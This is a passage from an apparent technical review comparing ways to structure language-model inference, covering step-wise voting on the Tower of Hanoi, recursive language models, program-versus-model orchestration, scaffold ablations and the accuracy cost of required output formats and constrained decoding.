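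Two methods with the same token limit can do different amounts of work. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) compared two tree searches under several limits. One merges partial solutions with similar meanings and permanently discards the branches it has not explored. It used about 2,000 tokens whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000, because it ran out of branches to explore, and its accuracy also stopped rising. The other became more accurate with extra tokens, but only after using a fixed number of tokens to get started.

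A token limit can also make the baseline look worse than it is. In a reasoning model, the thinking and the answer often share one limit, so a long chain may stop before it reaches an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that under tight limits, models given the same number of tokens did better with thinking turned off than with it on. A controller that splits the work into short calls avoids such cut-offs and could beat a truncated baseline for that reason alone.

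The baseline has changed since 2023 as well. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that models without reasoning training rarely backtrack or try alternatives on their own, whereas reasoning models do both within one long chain. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711 tokens, about a tenth of what DeepSeek-R1 used. Tree of Thoughts used an external program to add the backtracking and search that GPT-4 lacked in 2023, so its 70-point lead over a single chain is weak evidence of how much it would help a reasoning model. External methods can still help. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 79.8 to 86.7 percent when a program took the most common answer from many attempts, although each additional attempt takes as much computation as the first.

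### How small errors add up, and what voting does

Backtracking inside a long chain doesn't help much when a task has many exact steps and an error in any one can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it has about the same chance of completing 1,000 steps.

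The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because its length is easy to adjust. The solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2^D − 1 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from earlier that year in which leading reasoning models mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks (63 moves for six), but their success rate fell to zero with more.

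Meyerson and colleagues solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error per 1,000 moves would have less than one chance in 10^455 of finishing without a mistake. Their controller called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the disks' current position, and the model had to return one move and the new position. The controller passed that position to the next call.

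For each move, the controller collected replies until one had k more votes than any other. In the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with one another. Let p be the probability that a single reply is correct. A vote that the correct reply wins by k might consist of a wrong replies and a + k correct ones, in some order, which has probability p^(a+k) × (1 − p)^a. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a vote that the wrong reply wins, with probability p^a × (1 − p)^(a+k). The winning vote is always (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of a. The same ratio therefore holds for all possible votes together:

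```
P(correct reply wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 percent to 99.99 percent. For the whole 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of finishing without an error:

| Error rate of one reply | No voting | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
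|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

If nearly every reply is correct, reaching a lead of three takes only slightly more than three calls per step, so the whole puzzle takes just over three million calls. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Voting on longer sequences of moves would work badly. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at a 1 percent error rate per move, only about 1 reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the incorrect replies would still cost money. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

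The formula assumes that errors are independent and that p is above one half at every step. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23 percent. Some positions in the puzzle caused repeated errors. At one, the vote took 18 replies because the model kept reading the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one.

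To reduce such errors, the controller discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any that did not list all 20 disks exactly once. About 10 percent of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misread which disks it could move, then repeated its reasoning until it reached the token limit.

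With a lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Meyerson and colleagues had found that such models made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, at a much lower price. The error rate also stayed nearly constant as they added disks, which makes sense because the context for each move hardly grows.

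With such short contexts, the model sees only the current position and cannot detect an earlier wrong move, so the program relies on the vote to catch it. *LEAD* (2026) uses one-move calls as a baseline on the Tower of Hanoi and another puzzle. It has the model write the move and the new position separately, so that researchers can distinguish a poorly chosen move from an error in updating the position.

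### Having a program carry out the steps

A model can also solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing code for an interpreter to run, as in Gao and colleagues' word problems. This approach is often called program-of-thought prompting. For the 20-disk puzzle, a few lines of Python are enough:

```
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(n, source, target)
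        solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)

solve(20, 0, 2, 1)
```

An interpreter prints all 1,048,575 moves from the model's code without any voting. The model only has to get the code right once, so its errors don't accumulate with the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to test how reliably a model can carry out many steps itself.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how far models get without such help. In their main task, a model had to turn one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbouring items, writing down the list after each swap. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. In a second condition, the model could call a solver, an ordinary program that returns a complete solution.

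| Model | Unaided, over 20 swaps | With the solver, over 20 swaps | Depth at which unaided accuracy falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 78% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% | 27 |
| o3 | 38% | 93% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42% | 94% | 31 |

Reasoning models stayed accurate on slightly longer problems than GPT-4o did. Without the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88 percent on problems of up to ten swaps to 7 percent on those with more than 50. With the solver, it fell only from 94 to 82 percent. The remaining errors came from calling the solver incorrectly or miscopying its solution.

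The unaided accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. Guo and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's results with an error rate that starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The probability of an error-free solution with d steps is then roughly

```
exp(−0.02 × d − 0.0005 × d²)
```

At 30 steps this gives 35 percent, close to the measured 34, whereas a constant 2 percent error rate would give 55. They chose the numbers to match the same data, so the close agreement is expected, but the rising rate still fits much better than a constant one. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, where each move had a fresh context, the error rate stayed steady. The tasks and models differ, so this contrast only suggests that the growing context caused the rise.

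Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the architecture, arguing that attention spreads over more tokens as the text grows. Their evidence for this is limited. The spreading correlates with lower accuracy, but they estimate that the amount they measured accounts for only about 11 percent of the increase in errors that their model requires. Training on 5,000 correct solutions improved accuracy beyond 20 swaps by just 0.9 points, which they take as a sign of a fixed ceiling. However, they tried this on a single language model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger model or more training data might do better. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer with suitable parameters can follow far longer computations if it writes down each step.

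The exact depths will change with newer models and settings. The most recent model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort. The 8,192-token limit on all visible replies may have cut off some of the longest solutions.

A difference in computation cannot explain this result. GPT-4o wrote 1,847 tokens per problem on its own and 312 with the solver, which took less than a tenth of a second. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added only about one point.

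### Who supplied the steps

Another objection to the solver comparison is that the solver does the entire task and the model only has to copy the result. Guo and colleagues accept that this gives an upper limit on what delegation can achieve. The comparison tests whether a model can use a correct solution, whereas a model that writes its own code also has to work out what to compute.

The researchers supplied much of the solution in the other experiments too. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues decided that each step should combine two of the remaining numbers. That reduces the game to at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences, which an ordinary program can check in an instant. For the Tower of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues put a complete method in the prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.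 They did this to separate carrying out a plan from finding one, so their success is weak evidence about how the approach would perform on tasks with no known plan.

According to Fricke and colleagues, most tree and graph methods require users to write the prompts and design the structure for each type of problem. Developers also rarely tune the settings systematically, because every trial is expensive. This makes it hard to tell whether a method performs better because of its structure or because someone happened to choose good settings.

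Meyerson and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the model had to find the steps itself. For multiplication, it used some calls to propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others to vote on the proposals and solutions. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers, well above its score in a single call. The baseline was a single call, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of splitting the problem from the benefit of many more attempts.

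## Comparisons of who directs the work, the program or the model

In the Game of 24 and Tower of Hanoi experiments, researchers planned the steps and a program carried out their plan. A developer can instead give the model a goal and some tools, and let it choose what to do at each turn. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) calls the first arrangement, in which code sets the order of operations, an agentic workflow, and the second an agent. Many systems mix the two, for example by running fixed stages and letting the model choose the steps within one of them.

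### The case for the program

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for program control using a small task: fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model directing this task may fetch one page twice, skip another or start the report too early, because it samples every decision from a probability distribution. A three-line loop fetches all eight pages every time. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes but cannot rule them out, and they add up over a long task.

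Program control can also keep the context short. An agent must reread its history at every turn to track its progress, so its context grows with the number of steps. In Qi and colleagues' design, each model call receives the chain of calls that led to it, plus short summaries of finished branches. A code-review program, for instance, can start one call per changed file and keep only the findings. Ordinary code then removes duplicates and sorts the rest by severity.

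The program can prompt the model to choose the next stage and can then branch on the reply, so the program does not have to fix the whole path in advance. For an open-ended job such as looking for security flaws, the program can limit the number of steps and decide when to stop, while the model chooses each step.

Qi and colleagues tested a program of this kind on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps per task, it solved 93.5 percent of the tasks in the Chrome browser, 80.0 percent of those involving several applications and all of the operating-system tasks. On the public leaderboard, the same model without their program scored 78.5, 60.2 and 91.7 percent with up to 100 steps. Because these baselines come from the leaderboard, the two setups may differ in their tools and prompts as well as in what directs the work.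 Steps may also involve different amounts of work, since one function in their design can make several model calls. The overall scores, 86.8 percent with the program and 72.1 percent without it, are even harder to compare. They probably cover different tasks, because no single weighting of the three categories produces both numbers.

A program also guarantees only that a step runs. The loop ensures that the model writes eight summaries, but they may still be inaccurate.

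### The case for the model

The best evidence for letting the model direct the work comes from the training of reasoning models. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and proper use of formatting tags, yet the model learned to backtrack and try other methods without programmed rules for when to do so.

This weakens the argument that errors must add up. A bad decision ruins a run only if nothing later repairs it, and a model that recognises a dead end can turn back. A program can recover only in ways its programmer foresaw. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure, and accept that exploratory research or brainstorming may go better when the model directs the work.

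### How a recursive language model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model direct its own reading of inputs that may be far too long for its context. The procedure has five steps:

1. The controller stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the input is and shows it a short sample from the beginning.
2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example by searching for a word or splitting the text into pieces.
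3. The controller runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of anything it prints. Full results stay in variables.
4. The code can send any piece of text to a model in a sub-call. The sub-call has its own context, and its reply returns to the parent's session as a value.
5. The model writes more code until it has an answer, which the controller returns.

Suppose the input is a long list of questions, and the task is to count those that ask about a place. The model could write:

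```
labels = []
for line in context.split("\n"):
    labels.append(llm_query(
        "Does this question ask about a place? "
        "Reply only yes or no: " + line))
answer = labels.count("yes")
```

The loop makes one sub-call per question, and Python does the counting. These few lines can launch thousands of calls, while an agent that had to write out every sub-task as text would run out of room on a long list. Yang and colleagues' recursion theorems cover a simpler scheme where the model writes out each subproblem itself.

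Zhang and colleagues define recursion depth as the number of levels of sub-calls. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model. At greater depths, the called model gets its own Python session and can make further calls.

### What the sub-calls add

Zhang and colleagues used four tasks. CodeQA consists of questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers are spread across several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model must label nearly every line of the input and combine the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must consider nearly every pair of lines. The table gives percentage scores for GPT-5, then for the open-weight Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls.

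| Arrangement | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the context | 24 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 44 / 36 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58 / 50 | 70.5 / 38 | 46 / 44.1 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64 / 40 | 94 / 58 | 52 / 24 | 4.8 / 2.1 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58 / 66 | 88 / 46 | 36 / 43.5 | 43.9 / 17.3 |
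| Depth 1 | 62 / 56 | 91.3 / 44.7 | 56 / 48 | 58 / 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 66 / 54 | 92 / 68 | 56.5 / 26 | 65.5 / 19 |
| Depth 3 | 58 / 44 | 92 / 68.7 | 58 / 32 | 76 / 21.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, most of GPT-5's improvement comes from access to the input. The documents contain 6 to 11 million tokens, and GPT-5's context holds 272,000, so it scores zero without a way to search them. Storing them as a variable raises the score to 88 percent, even without sub-calls. OpenCode scores slightly higher with the documents in a file.

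OOLONG is different because its 131,000 tokens fit into GPT-5's context. Access through code alone lowered the score from 44 to 36 percent, while sub-calls raised it to 56. Zhang and colleagues observed that Qwen3-Coder had to classify lines by keywords when it couldn't use sub-calls to have a model read each line. On OOLONG-Pairs, adding one level of sub-calls raised GPT-5's score from 43.9 to 58 percent and reduced the average cost from $0.69 to $0.33 per task, partly because GPT-5-mini costs less than GPT-5.

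*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this comparison and concluded that recursion is not the main source of the gains. On CodeQA, adding sub-calls had opposite effects in the two experiments for both models. GPT-5's score rose by 4 points in Zhang and colleagues' original experiment but fell by 5.7 in the repeat, while Qwen3-Coder's fell by 10 points in the original and rose by 6 in the repeat. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so each is worth 2 points and chance could explain much of this disagreement. On OOLONG, sub-calls helped both models in both experiments, but GPT-5 gained 20 points in the original and only 2.5 in the repeat.

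How well a model directs itself also depends on human advice. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of linked subproblems. It solved 38.7 percent of them directly and 50.6 percent as a recursive model, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 percent and the overall score to 65.6 percent.

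Training can also improve a model's control code. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks. Before training, they used a program to fix common mistakes in the examples, such as marking the wrong text as the final answer. Fine-tuning raised the model's scores on the four benchmarks by a median of 28 percent and made it more than three times as fast. They separately trained an even smaller model with reinforcement learning on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, and its improvement carried over to inputs of up to a million tokens.

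### When deeper recursion hurts

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the method with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a phrase or number hidden in unrelated text. The other was OOLONG, with inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Each condition used 20 questions and was run once.

| Arrangement | Hidden text, DeepSeek | Hidden text, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
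|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Depth 1 | 85% | 90% | 42.1% | 60% |
| Depth 2 | 70% | 90% | 33.7% | 55% |

With recursion, DeepSeek's score on OOLONG rose from 0 to 42.1 percent, but this is not good evidence of better reasoning. Wang found that the model alone had located the answers but had written long explanations where the scoring program required a fixed format. Kimi K2 could already do the task alone, and recursion made its results much worse.

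Going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered three of the four scores, but with 20 questions per score, each drop amounts to three questions or fewer. The effect on time is much larger. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per hidden-text question on its own, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Sub-calls in this method run one after another by default, so some of the delay comes from the software.

Wang's logs contained three types of failure:

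- The model lost track of the input. Asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text, DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics.
- The model confused its code with its answer. Kimi K2 returned a Python print command in place of the number.
- The model kept checking and explaining. DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds on one OOLONG question, wrote out every stage of its working and did not give the answer in the required form.

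Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of depth varies by model. GPT-5 kept improving on OOLONG-Pairs down to depth 3, whereas Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 percent between depths 1 and 2. They attribute the decline to errors in the code Qwen3-Coder wrote, which multiply when every sub-call also has to write code. Without a warning in its prompt against making too many sub-calls, Qwen3-Coder also made thousands of them for basic tasks.

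These failures support Qi and colleagues' concern about letting a model write its own control flow. Roy (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, keeps the recursion but doesn't let the model write the control flow. A small library of tested operations splits the input and combines the results, and the model only answers the small subproblems at the end of each branch. Roy can therefore prove that the process will stop and calculate a limit on its cost in advance, but the model can no longer invent a different way to explore the input.

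### A model that writes the steering program

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, a system that divides control between a model and a program. A large planner model reads the task and writes an inference program, which directs many copies of a small follower model. In the experiments, GPT-4o was the planner and Llama-3.2-1B was the follower.

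One task was to write an 18-word sentence with "Glasgow" as the fourth word, "in" as the eighth and "and" as the eleventh. The planner's program has a function that adds one word to a sentence. The follower generates most of the words, but the function inserts the three required ones. If "Glasgow" is an unlikely continuation of "The year begins", sequential Monte Carlo will probably drop that draft. A second function checks the finished sentence. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again.

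Grand and colleagues tested tasks that involved writing sentences and paragraphs under such rules, and puzzles such as poems, shopping lists with a budget, and travel plans. They gave the planner handwritten programs for other types of task as examples. The table shows how often a text met all the requirements.

| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
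| Llama, with a program that checks finished texts | 11% | 79% | 25% |
| Llama, with sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 99% | 82% |

Comparing the second and third rows helps to separate the effect of steering from the benefit of extra attempts, because both methods used the same follower and could produce many drafts. On sentences, checking drafts only at the end gave 11 percent, while acting at every word gave 81 percent. Much of this gain comes from having the program count the words and place the required ones, which Llama does badly. On paragraphs, where Llama already met the rules more often, steering added only 9 points.

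The steered sentences were less natural. GPT-4o-mini rated their coherence 5.7 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for Llama's unsteered sentences and 7.7 for o1's. But DisCIPL was 80.2 percent cheaper than o1, according to MIT CSAIL's *New method enables small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*.

The reasoning model, which directed itself, had the highest validity on all three kinds of task. Its lead was largest on the puzzles, where the planner's programs also fell further short of expert-written ones. DisCIPL's planner cannot change its strategy while a program is running, whereas a recursive language model can look at intermediate results and write new code.

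### Removing the scaffold piece by piece

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) examined another kind of control, in which instructions tell the model how to reason. Smith's system designed algorithms to find short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. In each round, the model had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, change the code and later explain how the result differed from the prediction. An outside program ran the tests and kept improvements. The resulting algorithm scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a widely used tool. The score is the probability that an algorithm ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy.

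To test whether the prescribed method had helped, Smith ran ten versions with the same model, GLM-4.7, on a smaller development test. Each version had ten runs of 15 scored attempts, although Smith excluded one run from the analysis. For comparison, Smith collected 202 single attempts by fresh agents, 114 with the full instructions and 88 without the scaffold, and calculated the expected best score from 15 such attempts.

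| Version | Mean best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the test interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Full scaffold without comparing predictions with results | 0.854 |
| No scaffold, but with files that record earlier work | 0.850 |
| Full scaffold without notes on causes | 0.849 |
| *Best of 15 single attempts, expected* | *0.846* |
| No scaffold | 0.846 |
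| Full scaffold without predictions or lists of obstacles | 0.843 |
| Full scaffold with only an overall score as feedback | 0.832 |
| No scaffold, with only an overall score as feedback | 0.811 |
| Full scaffold with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 |

The full scaffold scored below the expected score of 15 unconnected attempts and used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for those attempts. Most of the scaffold's tokens went to rereading its own context. The minimal prompt used about 7 million tokens and was the only version that clearly beat both sets of single attempts. In the versions that kept the predictions, the result fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61 percent of the time, and this did not improve during a run.

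Ten runs per version are enough to distinguish the minimal prompt from the full scaffold, but not to rank the individual parts. Smith estimates that many of the smaller differences would take 27 to 45 runs per version to detect. The study also has no single attempts with the minimal prompt for comparison, so that prompt's lead may come from its shorter length rather than from repeated improvement. Smith had preregistered the assumption that removing parts would not help, so the opposite result is exploratory.

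The gains on the development test did not carry over to a separate test with 53 datasets. There, the best algorithm from the full scaffold scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874, and the best single attempt 0.876. In one run without the scaffold, the score on the separate test rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the development score kept rising.

All ten versions kept the outside program that tested the code and selected the best result. Smith's experiment is therefore evidence against prescribing how this model should reason on this task, but not against having a program check the model's work.

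### Control, extra calls or access to the input

A fair comparison would vary only whether the program or the model directs the work. Lwin and Kumar (2026) came close to this in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had three models translate COBOL programs into Python. Either an external program ran fixed stages of editing, validation and testing, or the model chose the tools, their order, and when to retry or stop. The prompts and tools were the same in both conditions.

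On average, the translations gave the right output for about 96 to 97 percent of test inputs in both conditions, with program control ahead by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the share of translations that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher under model control. Model control still trailed on average because its worst runs were slightly worse than those under program control. It also used up to 3.5 times as many tokens per successful translation. Since the model could choose when to retry, its additional successes may come from more attempts rather than better decisions.

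Alizadeh and colleagues' method shows how much extra attempts can help. Their system generates eight programs for exploring the input, keeps those that reach the most common answer, and picks one of these by combining the model's stated confidence with the length of its reasoning. Without any sub-calls, this raised GPT-5's scores from 65.2 to 74.1 percent on CodeQA and from 50.5 to 60.7 percent on OOLONG. They gave the methods the same time limits, but eight attempts can use far more computation than one in the same time.

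The information a model receives can matter as much as whether the model or the program directs the work. Lu, Crotty and Çetintemel (2026) present *Credo*, a system in which developers write rules for adapting a pipeline as it runs. They first tested fixed pipelines on 100 questions about company finances. With the same model and prompting method, changing how the program searched the documents raised accuracy from 43 to 64 percent at a similar cost. Smith's results on feedback are less consistent, because detailed feedback on each dataset gave better results than a single overall score in the versions without the scaffold, but not with the full scaffold.

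Interaction and control often change together. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) found that Qwen3-Coder reproduced more published results inside two coding agents than in a prompt-based workflow. The paper attributes the difference to both factors, so it does not show how well the model would do if a fixed program gave it the same opportunities to interact with its environment.

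To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give both designs the same tools, input access and token budget, and compare them with independent attempts that use the same budget. They would also need to account for training, because most of these experiments used models that had not been trained on the control scheme. The large improvement in Zhang and colleagues' small model suggests that a model's early failures at directing itself may be a poor guide to what it can learn to do.

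## Experiments on required formats and constrained decoding

A controller can use a model's reply only if it can find the parts it needs. Developers therefore often require a fixed format such as JSON, the notation with braces and named fields used earlier in the apple problem. They can request the format in the prompt, enforce it with constrained decoding, or both. Researchers disagree about how much requiring a format lowers accuracy, partly because their experiments vary different things.

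### The first measurements

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free-form and structured replies from five models. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format requirements became stricter. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76 percent with free-form replies, 75 percent when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 49 percent when the prompt also prescribed the fields. A required format helped on some classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

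Part of the loss had simple causes. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in its provider's JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems fell from 87 to 23 percent with prescribed JSON fields, but the scoring program could not read about 60 percent of its JSON replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no unreadable replies, so its loss must have another cause.

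Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, later found mistakes in the 2024 prompts. Two prompts told the model to choose one of "four" options but listed seven. Some worked examples for a task about shuffled objects covered unrelated subjects, such as distance running in Ethiopia.

### Separating the request from the grammar

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They tested ten models, six of them open-weight, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML (text between named tags), Markdown (text with simple symbols for headings) and LaTeX (a typesetting language common in mathematics). The prompts explained the format with a grammar, examples or both, and they ran each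 prompt with and without a mask that enforced the grammar.

The 144 comparisons with free-form replies cover six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, each format with and without the mask. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free-form replies in 72 comparisons and significantly higher in 4. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in logic puzzles and 6 in science. The science test was less likely to detect a small loss because it had only 198 questions, compared with 500 for each of the others.

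Across these models and tasks, accuracy averaged 61.5 percent for free-form replies, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 percent when the mask also enforced it. The request therefore accounts for about 4 of the 6 points lost. The mask raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56 to 92 percent without making the answers more accurate. When Lee and colleagues compared the same prompt with and without the mask, 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect was already present without the mask.

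The mask did more harm in mathematics. With JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it. Here the mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer. The XML grammar, for example, did not allow angle brackets in the reasoning, so a model could not write "y > 0". The masking theorem does not apply to such masks.

Lee and colleagues suspect that requesting a format hurts accuracy by changing how much the model writes. The structured reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71 percent of about 110,000 pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. When a model had answered a question correctly in free form, it answered incorrectly in a required format about a quarter of the time, and more than 40 percent of the time where the length of the reply had changed the most, in either direction. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the models sampled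 at random and answered each question only once per condition. The correlation also does not prove that length is the cause, since a model may write unusually short or long replies to questions that are difficult for it.

A required format can help when a model's free-form replies have problems. On the logic puzzles, one 32-billion-parameter model guessed without reasoning in 16 percent of its free-form replies, and a required reasoning field prevented this.

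On writing tasks, requiring LaTeX lowered quality scores by 5 to 16 points across five models. The scores hardly changed when Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands before another model judged the text, so the writing itself seems to have become worse.

### Newer commercial models

Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only requested a format. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to free-form replies, in percentage points.

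| Model | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

GPT-5.4 nano is the exception when a grammar is enforced. A JSON grammar did not hurt its performance, but an XML grammar cut its mathematics score from 88.9 to 29.5 percent. It wrote answers such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solutions. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 nano mainly on JSON and this training did not carry over to other grammars.

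In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found losses in commercial models when the required form was more complicated. The heavy version required the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, checked steps and an answer. The light version had a single reasoning field. Fan requested these forms in the prompt, without a mask.

On 100 hard mathematics problems, the heavy form lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7 to 52.5 percent. But 49 percent of its replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 it scored 84.0 percent, so most of the apparent damage to its reasoning came from the shorter limit. With the light form, it scored 90.3 percent, slightly above the 86.0 percent for free-form replies in the same batch.

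GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also fell with the heavy form, from 62.3 to 34.3 percent, although none of its replies reached the limit. When Fan asked for the same elements in ordinary prose, the model scored 53.7 percent, so the longer instructions alone explain less than a third of the loss. Fan proposes that keeping track of fields and brackets competes with reasoning when a task is almost too hard for the model.

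The evidence of a loss in accuracy is weaker for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 percent on 133 AIME problems in free form and 91.0 percent with the heavy JSON form. The difference is seven problems and could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loss in the main experiment, but its score with the heavy form fell from 93 percent in one batch to 60 and 63 percent in later reruns. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service. A shift of that size makes comparisons between runs on different dates unreliable.

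A format that leaves no room for reasoning can lower scores much more. GPT-4o's score fell from 56 to 17 percent when the JSON contained only an answer. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, which contains only the inputs for a tool, reduced its score from 60 to 10 percent.

### Constraints on the answer

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format the same and changed only the mask. Ten open-weight models solved the problems, and an eleventh extracted answers in one of the methods. The study tests three kinds of constraint:

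- A format constraint enforces the layout, such as the braces and field names in JSON, but allows any text as the answer.
- A validity constraint also uses what the task reveals about possible answers, such as the range of whole numbers on the AIME.
- A reasoning constraint requires something of the reasoning itself, such as a particular opening sentence.

The table shows accuracy on the last-letter task with four names. The models first reasoned freely, and the mask covered only the JSON answer.

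| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The validity constraint, which required exactly four letters, added 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B, the largest such gain in the study. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then began its answer with "oya". The constraint prevented it from stopping after three letters, and it completed "oyaa". This corrected a copying mistake made after correct reasoning, but the model had to work out the letters itself.

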